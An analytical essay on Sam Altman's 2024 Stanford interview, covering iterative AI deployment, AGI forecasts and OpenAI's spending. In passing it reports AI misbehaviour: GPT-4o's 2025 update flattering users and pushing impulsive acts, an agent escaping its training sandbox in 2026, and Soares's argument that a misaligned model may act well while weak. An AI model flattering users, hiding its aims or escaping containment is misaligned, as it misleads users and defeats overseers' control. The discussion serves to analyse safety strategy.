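# Sam Altman's April 2024 interview at Stanford: releasing AI in steps and the cost of building AGI

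## The event at Stanford and what Altman assumed about AI progress

On 24 April 2024, Ravi Belani, who teaches entrepreneurship at Stanford University, interviewed Sam Altman there before an audience of students. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In the interview, which lasted about 45 minutes, he argued that companies should release imperfect AI systems early and often. In the same answer, he said he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year. Both positions assumed that AI models would get much better every year and that each generation would probably cost considerably more than the last.

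### The seminar and the date

The interview was a session of the Entrepreneurial Thought Leaders seminar, a weekly talk series that is also a Stanford course, MS&E 472. The course is worth one unit and is open to the public, according to The Stanford Daily's *A new student's guide to Stanford's entrepreneurial ecosystem, part 2*. The Stanford Technology Ventures Program (STVP), the engineering school's entrepreneurship centre, runs the seminar. Belani teaches the course and also heads Alchemist Accelerator, which funds young companies that sell to other businesses. Before that he worked at the venture capital firm DFJ, where he helped back the company that became Twitch, according to STVP's *Building Billion Dollar Businesses [Entire Talk]*.

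Altman had attended the same seminar as an undergraduate. He studied computer science at Stanford for two years, then joined the first class of the startup accelerator Y Combinator with a social app called Loopt, and dropped out in 2005. He spent seven years on Loopt, ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, and co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Belani recounted this history in his introduction, at the start of the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024).

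The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talks AI development and society* (2024) reported that more than a thousand people queued outside the engineering building. The course had enrolled just over 400 students the previous spring. Belani asked the questions for about the first 24 minutes. Students then asked about subjects from electricity prices to space colonies, and Belani broke in when the discussion turned to OpenAI's board. Altman had turned 39 two days earlier, and the audience sang to him near the end, though he said he would much rather take another question. Afterwards he went to a smaller event with Mehran Sahami, the chair of computer science and his former professor.

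Stanford published the recording a week after the talk, on 1 May, and some reporters mistook the release date for the date of the talk. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promises "with a high degree of scientific certainty"* put Altman at Stanford "earlier this week". Hetzner (2024) did the same in *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*, a Fortune article of 3 May, nine days after the talk. The student newspaper published its report before four in the morning on 25 April, which rules out the later date.

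### OpenAI in April 2024

ChatGPT was then less than a year and a half old. Belani said it had reached 100 million active users within two months of launch, a record for an app. OpenAI's strongest public model was GPT-4, a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text). Microsoft had pledged to invest $13 billion in the company, according to Fortune (2023).

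Five months before the interview, in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, alleging that he was not "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale then interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. When it finished in March 2024, OpenAI announced that the board had expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his seat on the board. When a student at Stanford asked what he had learned, Altman answered that his team "totally could have run the company without me" and had done so for a couple of days. He said that when the board first called about his return, he refused because he was angry.

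The board could dismiss Altman because of OpenAI's ownership structure. The company began as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and kept the nonprofit in control. OpenAI explained at the time that investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, 100 times for the first round, and that anything above that went to the nonprofit. Belani called this structure a Russian doll. He pressed Altman on why a company worth close to $100 billion was designed to be under a very small nonprofit board that owed its duty to humanity and not to shareholders.

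Altman said of OpenAI's structure, "It's not what I would go back and pick." The founders had expected to run a research lab with no product, had no idea that they would need so much money for computing power, and had reached the structure gradually. He said that OpenAI would adapt it further. On 28 October 2025, the company turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit kept control and was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. Taylor (2025) announced this on the board's behalf in *Built to benefit everyone*. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns, and OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors.

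### Better every year, and dearer

In answer to different questions, Altman predicted "dramatically more capable systems every year" for many years to come. He said "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, would be a lot smarter than GPT-4. He added that GPT-6 could be a lot smarter again, and that "we are not near the top of this curve". He also insisted that the next model would be smarter across the board, rather than only on one test or in one subject, and he thought people still underrated what that meant.

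Altman's word "scientific" has real evidence behind it, but the evidence covers less than his phrase suggests. Later in the hour, he said OpenAI's founders believed at the start that they had an algorithm that learned, and knew that it got better with scale, though not yet how predictably. By 2024 the predictability was well documented. As developers add computing power and data, a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, which a company can extend to a model it has not built yet. But the company cannot use the curve to forecast which jobs that model will be able to do or when it will be ready.

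The GPT-5 forecast is also weak because OpenAI chooses the names of its models. Altman himself spoke of "GPT 5 or whatever we call that". A company that can hold back a name until it has a good enough model will rarely be wrong about a promise of this kind. The claim about yearly progress could more easily turn out to be false, so checking it is more informative.

Altman said much less about cost. Belani offered figures he had heard, about $100 million to build GPT-3 and $400 million for GPT-4, which he said had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He invited Altman to correct them, but Altman did not. Altman answered "Yes" when asked whether the cost would keep growing with each model, and "Probably" when asked whether it would grow multiplicatively. Those two secondhand figures and that "Probably" are the interview's only direct evidence that each generation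 costs several times more than the last. Other remarks are consistent with the idea. When Belani asked what problem he was wrestling with that nobody else was discussing, Altman said how to build really big computers, by which he meant the energy, data centres and chips as well as the machines. He also said, "with sadness", that if he were 19 again he would do AI research in industry and not at a university, because a researcher needs to be where the computing power is.

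His two main arguments depend on these premises. If models barely improved each year, society would have little to adapt to, and a gradual release would be hard to tell from ordinary product updates. Only a large expected gain could justify costs that multiply with each generation of models.

### Why he would not date AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, but definitions vary. OpenAI's website, as quoted by The Stanford Daily, defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". Belani used a less demanding definition that Altman had given in an earlier interview, software with the competence of a median human, and asked for his best guess at when it would arrive.

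Altman called his own definition of AGI "too loose" and said it left too much room for misinterpretation. The median human is also an odd standard, because a model can beat most people at law or chemistry while failing at things any office worker can do. But Altman's main objection was that people who ask when AGI will come want to know when the world will be very different, when the economy will work in another way, and when their own lives will change. He thought those dates could be far from any milestone in capability. He could imagine AI with the intelligence of a PhD in every field making researchers far more productive, and even doing some research by itself, without any detectable change in global GDP growth for years. He admitted that this had not been his original intuition and that he found it strange to think about.

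Altman said he had "given up on trying to give the AGI timeline" and pointed to yearly improvement instead. The answer is reasonable, and also convenient, since it gives no date he can be held to. A month earlier, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he had said he expected "quite capable" systems by the end of the decade and possibly somewhat sooner. At Stanford, when Belani asked him to picture success in 2030, he described a tool smarter than humans in many subjects that could write a complicated program, do research or start a business, in a world where people otherwise went on much as before.

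Altman later dropped this refusal and said that OpenAI could have an AGI-level system for internal use by the end of 2026, as ZN.UA reported in *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*. His objection to loose definitions still applies. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term had once been a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but by then it had no legal force. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that it had become a marketing term. That judgment is harsh but reasonable, because a term that each customer can define differently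 has little other use.

### How the forecast turned out

GPT-5 took longer than Altman's tone at Stanford implied. He sounded less certain that summer at the Aspen Ideas Festival, where he said "We don't know yet" about the model's progress but still expected a "significant leap forward", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is tempering expectations for GPT-5*. In February 2025 he said the release was "weeks/months" away and that GPT-4.5 was also coming, Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025, more than fifteen months after the Stanford talk. Altman compared using it to talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic", according to Fortune's launch report (2025).

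GPT-5 was a stronger model than GPT-4. OpenAI found it comparable to or better than human experts in roughly half the cases on work drawn from more than 40 occupations. Its reception was still mixed. Critics took it as a sign that making models bigger no longer made them much smarter. OpenAI's leaders answered that its gains were in specialised fields, and Altman said that "Most people are not physics researchers", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Defends GPT-5* reported.

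If the critics meant that progress was running out, later measurements contradicted them. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two most recent years of its analysis as in the two years before, and Epoch dates the change of pace to April 2024, the month of the interview. But the critics were partly right about bigger models. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI found that the top score had climbed by 14 points a year since then, against 6 a year for models of the older type. The improvement Altman promised arrived, and much of it came from a method that OpenAI had not yet shown the public when he spoke. He may well have known about it, but he said only, "We kind of know what to do."

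METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that agents can handle. By this measure, GPT-5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026, nine months after GPT-5's release, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable figures above 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are tidy and well specified, and METR cautions that agents do worse on messier work. Even so, the growth is fast enough to count as "dramatic" in most senses of the word.

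The step to GPT-6 is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. On LifeSciBench, a biology test where scores could still rise a lot, it moved only from 59.9% to 60.3%, which fits poorly with Altman's promise of a model smarter in every respect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's own launch table, which used version 4.1.1 of that index, put the gain at 0.3 points. None of these figures directly tests what Altman said, because he compared GPT-6 with GPT-5, and OpenAI released a series of improved models in between, which made each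 step look smaller.

OpenAI's competitors have made progress too. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for about a year, then lost first place to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, two months before Altman told the students that GPT-4 was the dumbest model they would ever have to use again. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead has since changed hands 17 times, and that models have held it for a median of about seven weeks. Altman's forecast has held for the field as a whole, though he did not claim that much. He has not grown more cautious, and in December 2026 he said that OpenAI's next class of models would be "the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe", according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

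## The argument for releasing AI in steps so that society can adapt

Altman made his case for early release after Belani called ChatGPT phenomenal and asked whether it concerned him that OpenAI had burned $520 million the year before. He left the cost to the end of his answer and first said that ChatGPT was "mildly embarrassing at best", but that it was important to "ship early and often". OpenAI believed in iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems to the public and correcting course after each one.

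Startup founders have long advised each other to release rough products early, because this shows them what customers will pay for. Altman gave a different reason for releasing AI in steps, saying that with AI in particular, "we really owe it to society" to work this way.

### How the loop works

In Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), Altman described a repeating process. OpenAI releases an imperfect model, and people start using it, some to cheat on their homework and some to do things he called amazing, while leaders and institutions get time to react. OpenAI learns where the model works well, where it fails, and what people want from it, both individually and as a society. It then corrects the product and releases a stronger model. Altman called this letting society "co-evolve with the technology".

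Altman gave two reasons for releasing AI in steps rather than building it in secret. The moral reason was that OpenAI would not be a very good neighbour if it built AGI "in a basement" while the world walked along blindfolded. The practical reason was that, in OpenAI's experience, "AI and surprise don't go well together". Altman thought the public would rather see AI arrive bit by bit and have some influence over it.

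ChatGPT complicates the second reason. OpenAI released it early and unfinished, but it was still the biggest surprise the public had had from AI up to then. So early release does not prevent surprise if the step is large, and Altman seems to have drawn that conclusion. When a student asked how OpenAI would deploy AGI responsibly, he said he was increasingly worried about it. He thought red teaming (paying people to attack a system before release) and outside audits were good but would not be enough. He said OpenAI used to release a major update every couple of years, but would probably need smaller, more frequent releases as its models got stronger, with closer attention to how people used each one. He admitted that it was "not super obvious to us yet how to do that", according to Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024).

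Altman also said that future developments could make iterative deployment the wrong strategy, though he named none. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* had listed help to malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and an unsafe race as things that could make the harms of release outweigh the benefits. Neither Altman nor the statement gave a threshold, so OpenAI would decide for itself when to stop. Altman told Belani in the same interview that his most dangerous weakness was a bias towards being "too pro-technology", and that when such optimism had been wrong it had been "pretty bad for a lot of people".

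### What the loop depends on

Small steps are the easiest condition to meet, and OpenAI has largely met it with a series of models between GPT-5 and GPT-6. But releasing more often does not slow the growth in ability. If a model's ability grows by *r* each year and the company releases a new version every *t* years, each release brings a jump of *r* × *t*. Cutting *t* from two years to three months makes each jump an eighth of the size, which should reduce the shock, but people still have to adapt to a total gain of 4*r* over four years. The company also has only three months to learn from each version before the next one replaces it.

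Society therefore has to adapt about as fast as the models improve, and no release schedule can guarantee that. According to Epoch AI's index, models have improved faster since the interview.

People must also be able to see the harm from each release, and the company must be able to reverse the release. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its own servers in a day, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work). One student asked what anyone could do about misuse, "especially with very strong open source models". Altman answered that people can build with a hammer or kill with one, and that a tight feedback loop was the best way for society to get the balance between safety and freedom nearly right. He did not say how the loop would work for a model that nobody can withdraw.

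OpenAI gets feedback most easily from its users, whose activity it can measure. It hears much less from people who are affected by the product without using it, such as a teacher marking homework that ChatGPT wrote or an illustrator who has lost commissions. Altman partly addressed this when asked about misuse, saying that governments and democratic processes should have "the loudest voice". But laws take years to pass, while a company can act on its usage data the same week.

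### Nate Soares's objection

In 2023, Altman sent a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* to Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how very capable AI could escape human control. The draft made much the same case that Altman later made at Stanford. OpenAI hoped that deploying weaker systems first would mean fewer situations in which developers have only one chance to get it right.

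Soares agreed with much of the draft, including its promise of growing caution, but he did not believe that releasing weak systems would help with the one-shot problems he expected. He gave little argument for this, though there is a straightforward one. If training leaves a model with aims its makers did not intend, the model may still behave well while it is too weak to pursue them against human opposition. Its good behaviour is then little evidence of how a later model, strong enough to succeed, would behave. That would first be tested with the strong model itself, and if it behaved badly, it may be too late for anyone to correct it and release a better one.

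He also expected sharp jumps in what AI can do, whatever release schedule a company followed. He suspected that the strategy was a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of making models more capable. He pointed out that researchers can learn from existing systems in other ways, such as by studying how they work inside. He thought that if progress in capability stopped at once, there would be many years of safety research to catch up on.

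In Altman's defence, most of what he hoped for at Stanford concerned schools, jobs, laws and habits rather than a model seizing control. People do need experience of a technology to adjust these. Even for loss of control, weak models can show milder versions of the dangerous behaviour, such as cheating on a test, while the consequences are still small. A developer working in secret would face the same one-shot problem with less practice and less outside scrutiny. Altman has also since conceded part of the objection. In April 2026 he wrote of iterative deployment, "We do not mean this as our only safety strategy", and added that OpenAI also had to make safe systems and continue its technical work on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend). He was not addressing Soares, but this is the closest he has come to answering him.

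I don't think that is a full answer, because the basement comparison leaves out the option Soares wanted, which was for developers to slow down. Altman compared building AGI in public with building it in private at roughly the same speed. Releasing models does not help developers slow down, and probably makes it harder, because a successful product brings in money for the next model and attracts competitors.

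### How fast Altman expected society to adapt

Altman expected daily life to change slowly. In 2030, he thought, people would have far more capable tools, but students would still be discussing startups. "The sun keeps rising", he said, and people "keep having their human dramas". He thought AI would change the balance of power between countries a lot, perhaps more than any other technology, but he had no deep answer about how. He also thought new technologies change things less than people expect in the short term and more in the long term.

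He had also said that PhD-level AI in every field might leave global GDP growth unchanged for years. US figures for late 2026 roughly match what he described, although they cover only one country. According to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, which is fast for the United States. But part of the upward revision to that figure came from business investment in the AI build-out, and building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone does useful work with them.

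Output per hour worked is a better test of whether AI makes people more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War, so the figures show no clear sign of AI yet. It is too early to say that Altman was right, because he was talking about the years after AI reaches PhD level in every field, and those have barely begun, if at all.

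Slow change in the economy would give society time to adapt, but Altman told Belani he worried whether people would work out "the new social contract" in the time they had. A social contract is the broad understanding of what people owe one another and can expect in return. Altman did not say what the new one should contain. In 2026 he was only slightly more specific, writing that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone could share in the value AI creates.

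Altman sounded more relaxed later that day in a conversation with Mehran Sahami. According to The Stanford Daily, he said people had reacted to GPT-4 with "two weeks of freaking out" and a belief that the world had changed forever, but now called it horrible and asked where GPT-5 was. He took this as evidence that society adapts quickly. But people can get used to a chatbot in two weeks without changing any exams, contracts or laws. Their boredom might also weaken the loop, because people who no longer find a system remarkable have less reason to ask how it affects them.

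Belani asked Altman whether he worried more about a cataclysm or about something subtle and pernicious, such as the harm TikTok does to people's attention. Altman took both seriously but worried more about the subtle dangers, because people already watch for the cataclysmic ones. When Belani pressed him to name an unknown danger, he joked that naming it would make it a known one.

The example of TikTok weakens the case for relying on feedback, though neither man remarked on this. Social media companies constantly release updates and measure their users' reactions in detail. If their products damaged people's attention, they did so despite a very tight feedback loop, because the companies were measuring how long people stayed.

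The last student asked Altman whether the prospect of something smarter than any human scared him. "It of course does", he said. He argued that people today are far more capable than their great-great-grandparents, with almost no biological change, because each generation inherits knowledge, tools and institutions, which he called scaffolding. He expected AI to add to that scaffolding, so that individuals would mostly notice that they could do more. This view is probably the deepest source of his confidence in gradual release. He and Soares disagree here, since the scaffolding that people have inherited so far had no aims of its own.

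### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A year after the interview, a failure at OpenAI tested the loop almost exactly as Altman had described it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and, by OpenAI's account, also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Users noticed at once and posted examples online. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

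The company fixed the problem quickly. It said afterwards that it had not fully appreciated how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier. It could hardly have learned this without releasing its AI to the public.

But feedback had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the one that limited flattery. The checks before release failed in a similar way. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests, which didn't measure flattery, looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

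OpenAI caught this fault through public feedback because the flattery was crude enough for people to laugh at. A model that flattered users slightly less would have earned the same good ratings without the ridicule, and might have stayed in place for months. Altman said he worried most about subtle dangers of this kind. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when trial results looked good, which means relying less on users' immediate reactions.

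### GPT-5.6 and its approved partners

In late June 2026 OpenAI took a much smaller first step, offering its new GPT-5.6 models only to a "small group of trusted partners", as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. The US government had asked for the limit because of security concerns, after an executive order called on AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), which cited The Information.

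About 20 partners got access, and the government approved each by name, which had never happened before with a leading American model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The department had cleared a wide release by 8 July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

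This was more gradual than anything Altman had outlined at Stanford. There is a good case for it with a model that might help people break into computer systems, because OpenAI cannot undo a break-in by withdrawing the model. A short period of restricted use gives testers a chance to find the worst problems while few people can exploit them.

The preview did much less for adaptation. Twenty vetted customers cannot show what society wants from a model, and no school or court can adjust in under two weeks. In Altman's account of the loop, OpenAI releases a model and then society responds, but in this case a government agency had to be satisfied before most people could use the model. OpenAI went along with this once but opposed making such previews a permanent requirement, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*.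 That opposition is slightly at odds with Altman's view that governments should have the loudest voice, though a company can accept public rules and still object to officials choosing its customers.

### What Altman and OpenAI hold now

Altman now expects society to have less time to adapt. He returned to Stanford in February 2026 to open TreeHacks, a student hackathon. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told the audience that second-year students would graduate (in about 2028) into "a world with AGI in it".

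Altman still supports this strategy. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out". He traced it to GPT-2, an early model whose weights OpenAI had been nervous about releasing, though he now thinks that worry was misplaced. He also extended the idea, saying that society should now build defences against what each new level of AI makes possible, for example by using models to secure important software before attackers can use them to break it. He expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

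In the same essay, Altman wrote that the behaviour of AI systems would become "increasingly difficult to predict" and gave this as a reason to deploy them iteratively. It is at least as good a reason to doubt that approach, because a company learns less from releasing a model when that model's behaviour is less useful for predicting the next one's.

His main reason for release has also shifted, from avoiding surprise in 2024 to preventing a concentration of power in 2026. In an August interview, he warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI and said that "society and the model will evolve together", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise describes a future with widely distributed power as safer. Wide access spreads the use of AI but does not give users a say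 in what OpenAI builds next.

The largest change came on 30 November 2026, when Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. At Stanford, Altman had described the opposite order, in which OpenAI would release a model first and correct it afterwards.

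An incident in September may explain part of the change. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment where it was being trained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Gradual release does not protect against this kind of accident, which happened before there was anything to release. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind.

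OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance on (geometric) average, its perplexity is ten. Lower scores are better. The measure is simple and developers already use it. But much of the progress since 2024 has come from reasoning models, and a model can get much better at reasoning without predicting ordinary text any better.

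Altman and Brockman suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin noted that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to developers that did not.

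## The remark about burning $50 billion a year and how it was received

Altman made the remark near the end of a series of questions about money, which began after Belani asked about the chip factories OpenAI reportedly wanted to build.

### Two questions about paying for AI

Belani started with secondhand figures for training costs, $100 million for GPT-3 and $400 million for GPT-4. Both were probably too high. *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the chip plan, gave very rough figures of $4 million and $100 million, a 25-fold increase instead of a fourfold one. Two more 25-fold increases would put the cost of training a single model above $60 billion.

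Belani then asked, "how do you capitalize that?", meaning where the money would come from. Altman said that giving people capable tools was "super valuable", and that he would bet on the ingenuity of the students and everyone else to find uses for them. The audience laughed when he added that someone "more business-minded" at OpenAI was probably worried about the spending, but he was not.

Belani tried again, saying that OpenAI had burned $520 million of cash the year before and asking where the "monetization source" would be. Altman first made his case for early release. He then said he "genuinely" did not care whether OpenAI burned "500 million a year or 5 billion or 50 billion a year", as long as it was on a "trajectory" to "eventually" create "way more value for society than that" and could "figure out a way to pay the bills". He finished, "we're making AGI, it's gonna be expensive. It's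 totally worth it."

Altman had answered two questions about money without naming a source of revenue when Belani moved on to 2030. He could have cited OpenAI's own revenue. Mollman (2024), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are 'playing a game of one-upmanship'*, noted that the Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion. Later in the hour Altman mentioned "this nice business", but only to say that OpenAI's founders had not expected to have one.

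### Where the $520 million came from

Belani gave no source for the figure. The closest published numbers are for 2022, although "last year" in April 2024 meant 2023. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reported from company documents that OpenAI projected a net loss of $544.5 million for 2022, excluding employee stock options. Later in 2023, The Information put the loss at around $540 million, citing three people who knew the company's finances. It also wrote "last year", which was correct then but would be off by a year if repeated in 2024.

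Revenue may explain the remaining gap of about $20 million. Kahn listed three kinds of expense: $416.45 million for computing and data, $89.31 million for staff and $38.75 million for other operations. These add up to the $544.5 million "loss", so that figure seems to leave out revenue. Fortune (2023) later put OpenAI's annual revenue before ChatGPT took off at $28 million. Subtracting that leaves about $516 million, which is very close to Belani's number, though this is only a guess at how he or his source arrived at it.

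A loss is also different from cash burn, which is the cash a company pays out minus the cash its business brings in. A loss can include accounting charges that involve no cash. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* puts OpenAI's cash burn at $340 million for the first half of 2024, a pace of $680 million a year. OpenAI was therefore already burning more than the lowest of Altman's three figures when he spoke, and the highest was more than 70 times its burn rate.

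The transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), a short clip of this exchange, has Belani saying that OpenAI "earned" $520 million. The transcript of the full talk has "burned", and his question makes sense only with that word.

### What the two conditions require

Let *B* be the cash OpenAI burns in a year and *V* the value that its work eventually brings to society, in dollars. Let *F* be the funds it can draw on in a given year, from its bank balance, investors and lenders. Revenue does not count towards *F*, because burn is what remains to be paid after revenue. Altman's conditions are then:

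- *V* is far larger than the total of *B* over all the years of spending.
- *F* is at least as large as *B* in every year.

Altman's "than that" could refer to a single year's spending, but only a comparison with the total spent over all the years would show whether the spending was worthwhile.

Anyone with access to the accounts can check the second condition. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had $1 billion in cash left before its funding round in the autumn of 2024, which would have lasted about a week at $50 billion a year. The round raised $6.6 billion, enough for about seven weeks at that rate. Axios' *Why OpenAI burns through billions* (2024) described it as possibly the largest venture capital round in US history. Altman's associates told The Information that he had privately suggested raising as much as $100 billion over several years, which would have covered two years at $50 billion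 a year.

Nobody can check the first condition while OpenAI is spending the money. "Eventually" sets no date and a "trajectory" is a forecast, so even five disappointing years would not prove that OpenAI had failed to meet it. In practice, only a shortage of funds could force OpenAI to stop. The decision is therefore largely up to investors, who need to know how much of the value will come back to them.

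### What the conditions leave out

Altman's conditions leave out the probability of success and possible harm, and they do not separate the value society gains, *V*, from the share investors can collect. If *p* is the probability of success and *s* is the investors' share, investors break even on average only when *p* × *s* × *V* is at least the total burn.

Suppose OpenAI burned $50 billion a year for five years, or $250 billion in all. The $50 billion comes from Altman's remark, and the other numbers in this example are invented. If success were worth $2 trillion to society, eight times the cost, it would meet Altman's first condition. With a 25% chance of success, the expected value is $500 billion, twice the cost. But if investors can collect only 10% of the value, they can expect $50 billion back on their $250 billion. They would need to collect half of the value to break even, and more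 than half to make up for the wait. At a 7% yearly return, money that arrives in ten years is worth only about half as much today.

The project in this example is good for society but terrible for the people paying for it. If they realise this in time, they will stop paying, and OpenAI will fail the second condition even if it could have met the first.

Accounting for possible harm can reverse the result for society too. A 5% chance that the project does $6 trillion of damage reduces the expected value by $300 billion, to $200 billion, which is less than the cost. Altman could hardly call this far-fetched, because Kahn quotes him as saying in January 2023 that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", an outcome no one can sensibly value in dollars.

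In April 2024, OpenAI still capped its investors' profits. Under the terms Kahn described, Microsoft could collect profits until it had made $92 billion, and the other investors and employees until they had made about $150 billion. Together, the caps came to $242 billion, slightly less than the $250 billion cost in the example. OpenAI could have offered new investors separate caps, but its structure was poorly suited to spending on this scale, and the company dropped the caps in 2025.

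Altman also didn't say who would bear the loss if OpenAI failed. Investors would at least have chosen the risk. Suppliers that build factories and power plants for OpenAI's orders would have chosen it less clearly, and people harmed by a dangerous system would have had no choice.

Altman offered value to society as a limit on spending, but it works better as a goal. His reasoning has some merit, because inventors usually collect only a small part of the value of what they invent, and a company that counted only its own returns would turn down many projects that are good for everyone else. He was also answering a question in a classroom, where nobody expects a detailed financial case.

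### How the press quoted him

The Stanford Daily reported the remark the next morning and kept both conditions. It placed the quotation after a sentence about why OpenAI's for-profit arm needed capital and left out Belani's question, so readers could not tell that Belani had asked about revenue and got no answer.

In Fortune, Hetzner left out the condition about value to society without marking the omission. He also attached the other condition to the next sentence, so Altman seemed to be saying that OpenAI would make AGI as long as it could pay the bills. In the talk, Altman said that he didn't care about the cost as long as OpenAI could pay the bills. Hetzner wrote that Altman "believes any cost is justified", and his headline called some breakthroughs "priceless". The omitted condition contradicts this, because if the value has to be far above the cost, some costs are too high. But nobody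 can check whether that condition is met, so it would not restrain spending much, and Hetzner's summary was fairer to the remark's practical meaning than to its wording.

Inshorts, which publishes very short news summaries, instead kept the part of Altman's remark about creating value for society and cut the part about paying the bills. This made him sound more like a philanthropist than the head of a company that needed investors.

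The remark spread through a headline in Analytics India Magazine, *I don't care if we burn $50 billion a year*, which continued the supposed quotation with "we're building AGI". Altman never said that sentence. The headline joined parts of separate sentences, changed "making" to "building", and used only the largest of his three figures, so that a hypothetical upper end looked like a budget. The article itself gave both conditions. Benzinga's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says 'We're Making AGI'* also gave them, and its headline kept the range from $500 million to $50 billion.

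Tom's Guide's *GPT-4 is the dumbest model* (2024) covered the question about the $520 million but omitted the $50 billion remark. It also changed Belani's earlier question to "How do you capitalize on that?" The added "on" turns a question about financing AI into one about profiting from it, and makes Altman's reply about giving people useful tools seem more relevant than it was.

### Praise, and talk of a bubble

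Published reactions in May 2024 were mostly headlines and short commentary that paid little attention to whether the conditions could hold. Tiwari (2024) quoted both conditions in *Is Sam Altman Crazy or a Genius?* and praised the commitment as "a bold new direction in AI research". Analytics India Magazine quoted two admiring users of X. One thought the sum a "minuscule price" for something that could transform humanity. The other wrote that Altman knew money would have no value after AGI. If so, that would be a poor reason to invest, because the repayment would also be worthless.

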